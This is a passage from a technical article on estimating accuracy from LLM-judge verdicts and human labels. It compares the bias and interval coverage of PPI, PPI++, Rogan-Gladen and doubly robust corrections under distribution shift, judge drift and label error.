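| Labels only | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| PPI++ | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Conditional calibration | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| PPI | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

No estimator gets all three right. The estimator that uses human labels alone is right in the last column only because the true accuracy happens to be the same in both sets.

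PPI's bias under label shift has a simple form. At accuracy θ, the judge's average error is

p − θ = (1 − q0) − (1 − J)θ

PPI subtracts the calibration set's average error when it should subtract the test set's. The term 1 − q0 cancels, which leaves

PPI bias = (1 − J)(θ_cal − θ_test)

Here the bias is 0.4 × (−0.25) = −0.10. The bias is zero for a perfect judge (J = 1) and equals the whole difference in accuracy for a useless one.

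The same reasoning works for any weight λ on the judge and for both label shift and error-rate shift. If δ is the change in the judge's test score caused by its new error rates, then

bias = (1 − λJ)(θ_cal − θ_test) + λδ

A small weight keeps the estimate close to the old labels, which is harmful if accuracy has changed, while a large weight lets the new verdicts move it, which is harmful if the judge has changed. Rogan-Gladen's weight of 1/J removes the error from a change in accuracy but makes the error from a change in the judge as large as δ/J, the same error that affects calibration shared between models.

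### From bias to coverage

Lee and colleagues simulated label shift with this judge and these sample sizes. They held the test accuracy at 0.5, varied the calibration accuracy from 0.25 to 0.75 and averaged 10,000 runs. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, but PPI, conditional calibration and the labels-only estimate were biased whenever the two accuracies differed.

The simulation measures bias but not coverage. A small bias that barely affects the coverage of a wide interval can greatly reduce that of a narrow one, so bias alone can't show how far the distribution can shift before coverage becomes too low. The simulation also favours Rogan-Gladen, because the judge's error rates never change.

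Checking coverage under a shifted distribution requires three changes to the simulation. First, the program draws the calibration and test sets from separate settings, each with its own accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Second, it counts a hit when the interval contains the test accuracy. Third, it uses a labels-only interval from 200 fresh test-population labels as the positive control, because the old labels used in the usual control may no longer represent that population.

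The bias formula and the usual standard errors predict the results for nominal 95% intervals:

| Calibration accuracy (test accuracy 0.50) | Labels only | PPI++ | PPI | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.45 | 70% | 78% | 91% | 95% |
| 0.40 | 18% | 33% | 79% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 95% |

PPI++ does worse than plain PPI under this shift, although its interval is narrower when the distribution doesn't shift. The weight that minimises its variance also keeps its estimate closer to the outdated labels.

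An evaluator can then look for the largest shift that keeps coverage above a chosen floor, say 90% for a 95% interval. One way is to increase the shift a point at a time until coverage falls below the floor, then rerun the settings near that shift with more repetitions. The normal curve gives a good first guess, because coverage falls to 90% when the bias reaches about 0.65 standard errors.

| Interval | Calibration accuracy can be too low by | Specificity can fall by |
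|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 2.3 points | any amount |
| PPI++ | 2.8 points | about 7 points |
| PPI | 5.7 points | about 4.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | any amount | about 4 points |

These tolerances are small and shrink as the data grow. With ten times as many labels and verdicts, PPI would tolerate a difference in accuracy of only 1.8 points.

The grid should include settings where accuracy and error rates change together, but those results need careful interpretation because the two biases can cancel. If accuracy rises from 0.375 to 0.50 while specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the first change biases PPI by −0.05 and the second by +0.05, so its coverage looks fine. A better system with more convincing failures could produce roughly this combination, but the two biases can't be relied on to be equal in size.

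### Labels that nobody chose at random

A calibration set can also be unrepresentative because of who labelled which items. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the example of crowdworkers who decline to rate highly sensitive content. PPI++ needs labels for randomly chosen items, and they found that its confidence intervals severely undercovered when the items were not chosen at random.

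Suppose an evaluator sends annotators 50 short conversations and 50 long ones. The annotators finish 40 of the short ones and approve 36, and they finish 10 of the long ones and approve 5. The approval rate among labelled conversations is 41/50, or 0.82. If the finished conversations are typical of their length, the true rate for all 100 is the average of 36/40 and 5/10, which is 0.70.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each label by the chance that its item was labeled. A short conversation had an 80% chance, so its label counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. A long one had a 20% chance, so its label counts five times. The estimate is (36 × 1.25 + 5 × 5)/100 = 0.70. The unequal weights reduce precision. The standard formula for effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares, which gives 32 for these 50 labels.

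A doubly robust estimator adds a prediction of the human label for every item, which can use the judge's verdict:

estimate = average over all items of [prediction + (R/labelling probability) × (label − prediction)]

R is 1 for a labelled item and 0 otherwise. This is the formula behind the efficient estimator, except that the labelling probability now varies between items. The name refers to the expected error for an item, which is a product:

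(1 − true labelling probability/assumed probability) × (prediction − true average label)

The error is zero if either factor is zero. In the example, suppose the evaluator wrongly predicts 0.8 for every conversation but the labelling probabilities are right. The weighted corrections add up to −10 over the 100 conversations, so the estimate is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. If the predictions are right but the labelling probability is wrongly set to 0.5 for every conversation, the corrections average zero and the estimate is again 0.70. With both mistakes, the estimate is 0.82, which is no better than ignoring the problem.

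Guerdan and colleagues extend the method to a target population with different raters or content by multiplying each weight by how much more common that kind of rater and content is in the target. In their simulations, the intervals stayed valid under more sampling bias than PPI++ intervals did. The method still assumes that the same kind of rater would give the same content the same average rating in both populations.

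### When one of the two models is wrong

Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, tested a doubly robust estimator for synthetic consumer panels, in which a language model answers surveys as if it were a customer. The simulated answer has the role of a judge's verdict, and human answers exist only for people who responded. The response model estimates each person's chance of responding, and the outcome model predicts the answer. The simulation made each model correct or wrong in turn, with 2,000 repetitions per setting, or 1,000 for the last row. These are the coverages of nominal 95% intervals:

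| How the data arise | Both right | Only response model right | Only outcome model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability sample | 95.2% | 99.4% | 88.2% | 0.4% |
| Response depends on recorded features | 95.1% | 99.9% | 92.6% | 81.3% |
| Panel has the wrong mix of people | 95.7% | 99.5% | 94.2% | 1.1% |
| Model answers differently from people | 95.1% | 99.9% | 93.5% | 0.1% |
| Response depends on the answer itself | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

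In the first four rows, one correct model was enough to keep the bias below 0.03 but not to give correct coverage, because the standard error formula is valid only when both models are correct. Double robustness therefore applies to the estimate but not to the confidence interval, and checking only bias would have missed the undercoverage.

Tigre and Souto then used real pairs of human and model answers and hid some of the human ones. Coverage was between 94.7% and 96.7% when the choice of which answers to hide depended on recorded features. It fell to between 0% and 4.2% when the choice depended on the hidden answer itself. The program withheld an estimate if any estimated response probability was below 0.001. This happened in 99 of 12,000 attempts, and the program counted each as a miss.

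The bias in the last row of the table can still be corrected if the judge has stable error rates. Suppose half of the items are good, and annotators finish 80% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. The labelled share of good items is then 0.57. If the finished items are otherwise typical of good and bad items, the labelled set differs from the full set only in its share of good items, which is label shift. With the usual judge, Rogan-Gladen gives the right answer, 0.50, while a doubly robust estimate that uses the verdicts gives 0.54. The Rogan-Gladen correction fails if annotators skip the bad items that are hard to assess and the judge also gets those wrong.

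A response model also needs records of the people who didn't respond. Tigre and Souto require a list of everyone invited that gives each person's recorded features and simulated answer and shows whether they responded. The equivalent for a judge-based evaluation is a log of every item sent to annotators, including the ones they skipped.

Tigre and Souto also report a mistake in an earlier version of their method. Its correction term cancelled out algebraically for every observation, so it corrected nothing, yet the method appeared to remove up to 99.5% of the bias. The estimate relied mostly on the mean of the human answers. Comparing any new correction with the labels-only estimate should expose this kind of error.

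### Fresh labels

The most reliable fix is to label a random sample of the new test items, which restores the conditions that PPI++ needs, whatever kind of shift occurred. The sample can be small. In the label-shift example, PPI++ with 50 fresh labels has a 95% margin of about ±0.11, close to the margin of about ±0.105 for Rogan-Gladen with 200 old labels, and it needs no assumption about the old data.

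The 50 fresh labels are too few to check reliably whether the old error rates still hold, so passing that check does not justify keeping the old correction. About 25 of the fresh items would be bad, and comparing them with 100 old bad items would detect a fall in specificity from 0.7 to 0.6 only about 15% of the time.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, found a similar advantage for fresh labels when judges report a probability that an answer is correct. They fitted an adjustment to these probabilities using labels from one task and applied it to another, in 1,176 transfers across 13 judges and eight kinds of task. The transferred adjustment did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for a simpler adjustment fitted to 16 labels from the new task. Their labels came mostly from automatic rules such as unit tests, and each task had only 40 items.

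They also tested whether the difference in accuracy between two tasks could predict when the adjustment would fail. Its correlation with failure was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. A formal test based on the difference rarely gave false alarms, but it had only 13% power even with 1,024 labels. An evaluator with that many labels from the new task would do better to use them directly than to run the test.

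### Reweighting and separate error rates

If only the mix of items changes, an evaluator may be able to correct for the shift using recorded features. For example, the judge from the section on bias is lenient towards long answers and strict with short ones. Half of the answers are long in the calibration set, compared with 80% in the test set, and 60% of each kind are good in both sets. The judge treats each kind of answer the same way in both sets, accepting 77% of long answers and 49% of short ones, so its test score is 0.714. The true accuracy is 0.60, but PPI gives 0.68 and Rogan-Gladen gives 0.75.

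Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as these, correcting each group and then combining them, which gives 0.60 here. Reweighting instead weights each labelled item by how common its kind is in the test set relative to the labelled set, so long answers count 1.6 times and short ones 0.4 times. Zhang, Belloni and colleagues (2025) use such weights in *Fisher Random Walk* to estimate human preferences between models for a new mix of prompts.

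With two lengths, the weights are easy to calculate. With free text, a program usually has to estimate them by training a classifier to tell old items from new ones. Afrin and Shihab prove that exact weights recover the error on the new task if, for any given judge input, the chance of a correct answer is the same on both tasks, and if every kind of new item also occurs among the old ones. When estimated weights fail, one of those conditions may be false, the classifier may be poor, or the sample may be too small.

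They used simulations to separate these causes. In one artificial dataset, correct reweighting has to help, which tests the code. Another reverses the relation between the judge's score and the truth but leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so no reweighting can help. The code passed, and they traced the failure on real tasks to the features used to represent the text. Any reweighting study would benefit from both controls.

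### Widening the interval from past errors

An evaluator with a history of evaluations can treat the next shift as a random draw from past ones. Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, propose this for any cheap measurement that stands in for an expensive one. It needs only summary results from past evaluations that had both:

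1. For each past evaluation, subtract the human estimate from the judge-based one.
2. Average these differences to get the typical bias, B.
3. Take the variance of the differences and subtract the part that sampling noise explains. The remainder, S², is the variance of the bias between evaluations. If it is negative, set it to zero.
4. Report (new estimate − B) ± 1.96√(standard error² + S²).

Suppose the judge has typically scored systems three points too high, with a spread S of four points. A new system scores 0.60 on 1,000 verdicts, with a standard error of 0.0155. The ordinary interval is 0.60 ± 0.03 and the adjusted one is 0.57 ± 0.084. Unlimited verdicts would narrow the adjusted margin only to ±0.078, because they don't measure how the bias varies. The starting estimate can also come from PPI or another correction, and B and S then describe the remaining bias.

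In the simulations, plain PPI lost coverage as each dataset grew. PPI with exact weights for the mix of items had close to nominal coverage when only the mix changed, but it failed when the relation between the proxy and the truth also changed. The adjustment made coverage much more stable. With only five datasets, four of them past, B and S were noisy and coverage sometimes dipped. Bootstrapping the past datasets reduced this problem.

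Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues also used a text classifier to estimate the share of toxic comments on 25 news sites. The classifier's 95% intervals overlapped the intervals from human labels on 64% of sites before the adjustment and 96% after it. Overlap is a lenient standard, since two independent and valid 95% intervals of similar width overlap about 99% of the time. The adjusted intervals were 1.3 times as wide as those from the human labels, so the classifier was a poor substitute for human labelling on these sites.

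The coverage guarantee is an average over many shifts, so a coverage simulation should draw a new bias in every repetition. The guarantee does not apply to a single new system unlike any in the history.

### Did the system change, or the judge?

When a judge's scores fall during continuous monitoring of a product, the product may have become worse or the vendor may have changed the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these cases with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled items that the current judge rescores repeatedly. Because the items and labels never change, any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from a change in the judge.

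The test for such a movement works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. Each rescoring is a bet that the gap has moved from its starting value. If the judge is unchanged, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever grows tenfold is at most one in ten, however often someone checks. An ordinary test repeated on a rolling window lacks this guarantee, and on one of Li's two datasets it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

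A second test watches the product's scores. If both raise an alarm, the method blames the judge, provided that the anchor alarm comes first or follows within a set number of items. Li tried this with 200 anchors, rescoring one for every five product items:

- After a real change of judge from one Gemini model to another, the anchors detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries. They never blamed the product.
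- After a stricter scoring prompt, with a window of 300 items, the method correctly blamed the judge in 110 of 120 runs on responses and in all 120 on summaries.

The method performed much worse with sparse anchors. With 50 anchors, one rescored for every 20 items, it wrongly attributed a simulated change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs on responses, because the product alarm came first. The method can also miss a change that affects only one topic, and when the judge and the product change together, it reports only the change in the judge.

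An anchor test that detects no change shows only that the judge still treats the old items as before. If a new version of the product makes mistakes that an unchanged judge is more likely to accept, the judge's error rates on the product's answers change while the anchor results stay the same. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found this pattern among coding agents. Detecting it requires human labels on the new version's answers.

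### What only new labels can show

Suppose the judge accepts 65% of a large new test set. All of these situations would produce that figure:

| True accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The verdicts and the old labels are the same in each case, so any correction based on them returns the same interval. That interval would have to run from 0.50 to 0.75 to cover the truth in all three. Afrin and Shihab prove a similar general result for probabilities. Without assumptions about how labels relate to the new items, no method that uses only old labels and unlabelled new items can guarantee a calibration error below 0.25.

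Unlabelled data can reveal some shifts, such as a change in answer length or in the share of answers accepted, but they can't rule out other important ones. If the evaluated system's accuracy falls from 0.50 to 0.40 while the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and its sensitivity stays at 0.9, the judge accepts 60% of items both before and after. Tracking the acceptance rate would therefore miss the change.

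Agreement between several judges doesn't show that they are right either, because they can share a mistake. They can also agree on a ranking but give very different scores. In one of Tigre and Souto's datasets, three language models ranked Democrats, independents and Republicans in the same order by warmth towards the Democratic Party. Their average scores for Democrats ranged from 55 to 90 on a 100-point scale, and the human average was 73.

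An analyst who cannot get new labels can still estimate how far the judge's error rates might have moved and report the resulting range of accuracies. If sensitivity and specificity could each have changed by up to five percentage points from 0.9 and 0.7, an acceptance rate of 65% is compatible with any accuracy from 0.50 to 0.67, before allowing for sampling error.

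## Repeating the check on real verdicts and human labels

A simulated judge has whatever error rates the programmer gives it. A resampling check uses a real judge's errors instead. It needs a pool of items that all have both a human label and a verdict, and it takes four steps:

1. Compute the mean human label over the whole pool and treat it as the truth.
2. Pick m items at random and hide the human labels of all the others.
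3. Compute each interval from the data that remain visible.
4. Record whether the interval contains the pool's mean, restore the labels and repeat.

With binary verdicts and randomly chosen labels, repeating the check on real data is much like running a simulation, because the result again depends only on the counts of the four possible pairs of label and verdict. In R-Judge these counts are 274, 23, 97 and 172, and a synthetic dataset with the same counts would give the same result as the real conversations. The check therefore tests only one cell of the simulation grid, although that cell occurs in practice. More repetitions measure coverage in that cell more precisely but add no information about other judges or other values of θ.

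### Why a finite pool raises coverage

The pool's mean is easier to estimate than a population mean because the labelled items are part of the pool. If the experimenter reveals every label, the labels-only estimate equals the target, but the usual formula still gives an interval of nonzero width.

To see how large the effect is, suppose the pool is itself a random sample of N items from a population with rate θ. An estimate can miss θ because it misses the pool's mean or because the pool's mean misses θ. With random labelling these two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. The usual standard error (SE) allows for both, but the check involves only the first:

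variance in the check = SE² − θ(1 − θ)/N

The reduction is the same for every unbiased method, so it matters most for the narrowest intervals. With 100 labels from R-Judge's 566 conversations, a correct 90% interval should contain the pool's mean about 93% of the time if it uses labels only and 94% if it uses PPI++. If the judge's correlation with the experts were 0.9, the PPI++ interval would contain it 98% of the time.

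This check can overstate coverage by a few percentage points, which is enough to hide a faulty interval. On R-Judge, a PPI++ interval that was 13% too narrow would have about 85% coverage on fresh data but would still pass this check with 90% coverage.

Using the mean of the hidden items as the target, as the MMLU-Pro study did, lowers the coverage of a labels-only interval instead. These are the expected coverages of a correct 95% labels-only interval:

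| Share of the pool with visible labels | Target: whole pool | Target: hidden items | Fresh draws with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| 33% | 98% | 89% | 95% |
| 50% | 99% | 83% | 95% |

The last column shows the simplest fix, which is to draw all m + n items from the pool with replacement in each repetition, as the television-news test did with whole broadcasts. The pool then serves as the population, so its mean is the right target for an ordinary interval. If the procedure also trains a predictor on the labels, all copies of an item need to stay in the same training fold.

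### Two studies on Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues tested the adjusted Rogan-Gladen interval on six early chatbots, whose win rates ranged from 21% for LLaMA-13B to 85% for GPT-4. GPT-4.1-mini judged pairs of answers that people had already voted on. Each of 100 random splits used a tenth of the pairs as the calibration set.

| Model | Coverage of the 95% interval | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 95% | 0.26 |
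| Alpaca-13B | 96% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 0.21 |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 97% | 0.26 |
| LLaMA-13B | 99% | 0.27 |
| Vicuna-13B | 99% | 0.18 |

With 100 splits the Monte Carlo error is about 2.2 points, so none of these figures differs clearly from 95%. A single figure can't rule out mild undercoverage, since a method with 92% coverage would cover the target in at least 95 of 100 splits about 18% of the time. The six figures together are better evidence, because they average 97%, which is more than two standard errors above 95% if the results for different models are independent. A finite pool would produce a small excess like this. Lee and colleagues don't make clear whether the target is the win rate in the whole pool or among the held-out pairs, but for Rogan-Gladen either choice raises coverage slightly.

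They also checked how often the scores put all six models in the right order. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the uncorrected scores did so in none of 100 splits and the corrected scores in 37. With GPT-4.1, the correction reduced the number of correct rankings from 86 to 46, so a correction that gives valid intervals can still be a poor way to rank models. That judge's raw ranking was already good, and the small calibration set added more noise than the correction removed. When 40% of the pairs had visible labels, the corrected scores again did better, with 75 correct rankings to 61 for the uncorrected scores.

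Chen and colleagues used newer votes on three pairs of models. Claude Opus 4 faced Gemini 2.5 Flash in 493 battles, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 414 and Qwen3-235B in 494. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a tenth of the battles kept their human votes. With 1,000 splits, the Monte Carlo error in the estimated coverage of the 90% intervals was about one percentage point.

| Interval | Coverage | Mean width |
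|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 0% to nearly 100% | Not given |
| PPI++, efficient estimator, maximum likelihood | Near 90% | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 0.76 to 0.96 |

The Rogan-Gladen intervals overcover for the same reason as in the simulations with weak judges. On the Qwen pair, both judges had an estimated J of only 0.14.

The judge-only interval failed completely for both judges on the Qwen pair and for GPT-4o-mini on the Gemini 2.5 Pro pair, but had almost perfect coverage for GPT-5.2 on the Gemini 2.5 Pro pair. These extremes come partly from the resampling. Every split averages the verdicts on 90% of the same pool of battles, so the judge's mean barely changes between splits, and the interval covers the target in nearly all of them or almost none. With a pool of 493 battles, a judge with a two-point bias would show 99% coverage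 under this resampling, compared with about 78% on fresh battles. A judge with a five-point bias would show 7% instead of 32%.

The published PPI++ intervals are also puzzling because they are wider than labels-only intervals, when they should be at least as narrow. Chen and colleagues did not include a labels-only interval, but at the 90% level its width would be about 0.24 with 49 labels and 0.26 with 41. Either the confidence level or the number of labels probably differs from the description. As published, the results support the coverage of PPI++ on Arena data, but they don't show that using the judges reduced the number of human labels needed.

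### R-Judge with strata and stated confidence

The R-Judge case study by Martinon and colleagues does include the labels-only control. In each of 1,000 runs, they hid all but 100 expert labels, and they tested nominal confidence levels from 55% to 95%. Besides PPI++, they tried two methods that use information beyond the verdicts.

Stratified PPI++ divides the conversations into the benchmark's five application areas, such as finance and programming. It selects more conversations for labeling from areas that are larger or have more variable verdicts, and it fits a separate weight λ in each area. In active sampling, the judge states its confidence in every verdict, and conversations with less confident verdicts are more likely to go to the experts. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for the unequal chances of selection.

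| Method | Mean width of the 90% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.164 | 100 |
| PPI++ | 0.137 | 143 |
| Active sampling | 0.135 | 148 |
| Stratified PPI++ | 0.131 | 157 |
| Judge only | 0.066 | Not meaningful |

Coverage followed the nominal level for all the methods that used expert labels, despite the judge's 13-point bias. The labels-only width comes from the ordinary formula, which makes no allowance for the finite pool, so that interval's true coverage should be about three points above 90%.

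Real data are more informative about the last two corrections than about plain PPI++, because the four-colour urn no longer describes those corrections. Their performance depends on how the judge's errors vary between areas and on whether its stated confidence predicts its mistakes, and anyone writing a simulation would have to guess both. Here the extra information was equivalent to only 5 to 14 more labels. The gain may differ on private data, because R-Judge is a public benchmark and the judge could have seen some of its labels in training.

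### What random splits cannot reveal

In all of these checks, the experimenter chooses the calibration items at random, so they represent the hidden items. The checks therefore can't test the shifts that make old calibration labels unreliable. Testing those shifts on real data requires a split that isn't random. An experimenter could calibrate on four of R-Judge's application areas and test on the fifth, or calibrate on old Arena battles and test on new ones. The human labels on the test side would show how far the interval missed.

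Random splits also hide the effect of clustering. If the target is the pool's mean and the experimenter picks single items at random, the ordinary labels-only interval is valid however similar the items in a group are. On the DROP reading benchmark, this interval would pass the check even though its standard error is about a third of what it should be for new passages. Redrawing whole passages instead of single items would show that the interval is too narrow.

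A check on one dataset can also mislead readers about which method is better. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared PPI with design-based supervised learning (DSL), a doubly robust method that trains a model to predict the expert label from the machine's label and other features. Both methods estimated the coefficients of a logistic regression on Amazon reviews, British news articles, short biographies and German tweets, with labels from four models and 250 repetitions per setting.

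Averaged over the datasets, PPI had a smaller error than the expert labels alone at every number of labels, and DSL usually had a much smaller error than either. On the news articles, however, DSL had a larger error than both at every number of labels. The researchers ruled out poor convergence as the cause and found no property of the dataset that predicted the failure. An analyst who tested only the reviews would have drawn the opposite conclusion about DSL from one who tested only the news articles.

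The benchmark measured how far estimates fell from a regression fitted to all the expert labels, so it provides no evidence on coverage. Both methods also produce intervals, and counting how often these contained the full-label result over the same 250 repetitions would have estimated 95% coverage to within about 1.4 points. The finite pool also affects the benchmark's results, because the error of the labels-only estimate must reach zero once every item has a label.

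### When nobody has labelled the whole pool

A complete set of human labels is often unaffordable. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) estimated how much private grant money to US universities was for research. Four automated classifiers, three of them language models, labelled all 121,070 distinct descriptions of a grant's purpose in the data, but people read only 651 of them.

Without human labels for the rest, there is no pool mean to use as the truth. Koomullil instead used synthetic truths, complete sets of labels that the experimenter treats as correct. This approach keeps the real descriptions, dollar amounts and sampling plan, so it mixes resampling and simulation. The experimenter again chooses how the classifiers relate to the truth, and results under one synthetic truth may not hold under another.

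One simulation refits the predictor in every repetition. When an evaluator uses the same labels for several steps, such as selecting a prompt, training a predictor and correcting its bias, the check has to repeat all of those steps on each new sample. A check that keeps the fitted predictor fixed leaves out the error from fitting it.

Koomullil also made some truths deliberately difficult. In a separate test of a rule for accepting machine labels without human review, one truth had an error rate just above the permitted level, and another placed the errors on the descriptions with the most money. The rule never exceeded its permitted error in 200 redraws under any of four truths, which puts an upper bound of about 1.5% on the chance of a violation under each. The intervals for single universities had undercoverage at every size of institution. Undercoverage also occurred when the method of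 choosing descriptions for people to read gave some almost no chance of selection, a weakness shared by active sampling of the kind tested on R-Judge. Giving every description a minimum chance of selection improved coverage.

### The judge's prompt, temperature and model

The Arena and R-Judge checks reuse one stored verdict per item. They change which human labels are visible, but the judge, its prompt and its temperature (which controls how random its output is) stay the same.

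Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much such choices matter. In the safety experiment, three judges graded 141 responses with five wordings of the prompt, three temperatures and eight repetitions, a total of 50,760 calls costing about $12. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance, and prompt wording for about 4%. Leaving this variation out of the intervals reduced their coverage from 93% to 80% in the safety experiment, and from 93% to 49% for ratings of political ideology.

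As with a biased judge, adding more items makes the undercoverage worse. Suppose the target is a judge's average score over all reasonable wordings of its prompt, and the average for a single wording typically differs from that target by two points. If an evaluator uses one wording and treats the items as the only source of error, a 95% interval has about 93% coverage with 100 items, 78% with 1,000 and 37% with 10,000.

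Messing treats items and prompt wordings as random because a benchmark could have used others, and temperature and model as fixed because the researcher chooses them. With only about three prompt wordings or judges, even the corrected intervals had 80% to 90% coverage. Cluster-robust intervals have a similar problem when there are few groups. A parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model, brought coverage back to the nominal level.

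These results concern the average score that a measurement process would produce. The safety and ideology targets contain no human labels. When the estimand is θ, the mean human label, changing the judge's prompt can change its verdicts but not θ. The usual judge, with q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9, accepts 60% of items when half are good. A more lenient prompt might change these rates to 0.6 and 0.92, raising acceptance to 66%. PPI subtracts an average error of 0.10 with the original prompt and 0.16 with the lenient one, so both estimates centre on 0.50.

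If a corrected interval has 95% coverage with every prompt, it also has 95% coverage when the evaluator picks a prompt at random. The choice of prompt, temperature or judge then affects the interval's width but not its coverage. Messing did not test this, but Koomullil's results fit the argument. The totals from eight predictors ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion before correction and differed by at most $0.4 billion afterwards. This doesn't prove that the corrected total is right, because all eight used the same human labels.

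The argument holds only if the configuration is the same for the calibration and test sets and the evaluator chooses it without looking at the calibration labels. Changing the prompt between the two sets shifts the error rates. In another of Messing's experiments, 45 configurations each agreed with the majority of human raters on 66% to 84% of 50 responses. Picking the best of them on those 50 labels and then using the same labels for the correction would be tuning on the calibration set.

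Testing the argument on real data would take little effort. An experimenter could store the verdicts from several judges and prompts, pick one judge-prompt combination at random in each repetition, and compute the corrected interval. Its coverage of θ should stay at the nominal level, while the judge-only interval should shift depending on which combination is picked.

No correction of the judge removes variation in the evaluated system. If a developer tests a chatbot with one system prompt, the human labels describe the answers it gave under that prompt. To compute an interval for its quality under the many prompts that customers will write, the developer needs answers from a sample of those prompts and must treat each prompt as a cluster.

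### When the human labels are wrong

None of these checks can detect mistakes in the human labels, because θ includes those mistakes. Suppose 10% of an agent's runs are really unsafe, and reviewers mislabel 5% of the unsafe runs and 5% of the safe ones. They will call 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14% of the runs unsafe. A labels-only 95% interval would contain the real 10% about 79% of the time with 100 labels and about 5% of the time with 1,000. A resampling check would show coverage of about 95% in both cases because its target is 14%. A perfect judge would not help, because PPI would move its accurate estimate of 10% to 14%.

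Koomullil's three readers agreed on whether a grant was for research for 77% of the 651 descriptions, which accounted for 91% of the dollars. When one of them reread 150 descriptions some weeks later and sorted them into research, not research and unclear, 75% of the answers were the same as before. The first reader's labels gave a 95% interval of $10.3 billion to $12.2 billion. After the three readers discussed the 152 descriptions they disagreed on, the estimate was $13.5 billion, well above that interval. The choice of reader could move the total by $3.9 billion, 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval. The correction had nearly eliminated the differences between machines, so most of the remaining uncertainty came from the human labels.

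The labels from the discussion may also be wrong. The readers could see their first answers during the discussion, and they did not revisit the descriptions they had already agreed on.

Averaging across several raters reduces random disagreement. For the 50 responses in Messing's comparison with human raters, individual raters agreed only moderately, with a coefficient of 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The average of all nine raters had an estimated reliability of 0.85. But averaging can't remove an error that the raters share, such as missing the same subtle security flaw.

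A simulation can include label errors by first drawing a hidden true state, then a human label and a judge's verdict that can each be wrong. The experimenter records how often the interval contains the true rate and how often it contains the mean human label. To set the error rates, the experimenter needs a more reliable standard than the ordinary labels for at least a small random sample, such as a longer expert investigation or a test that runs the agent's code. If no better standard exists, the experimenter can have several people label the same sample independently and report the interval from each person's labels.
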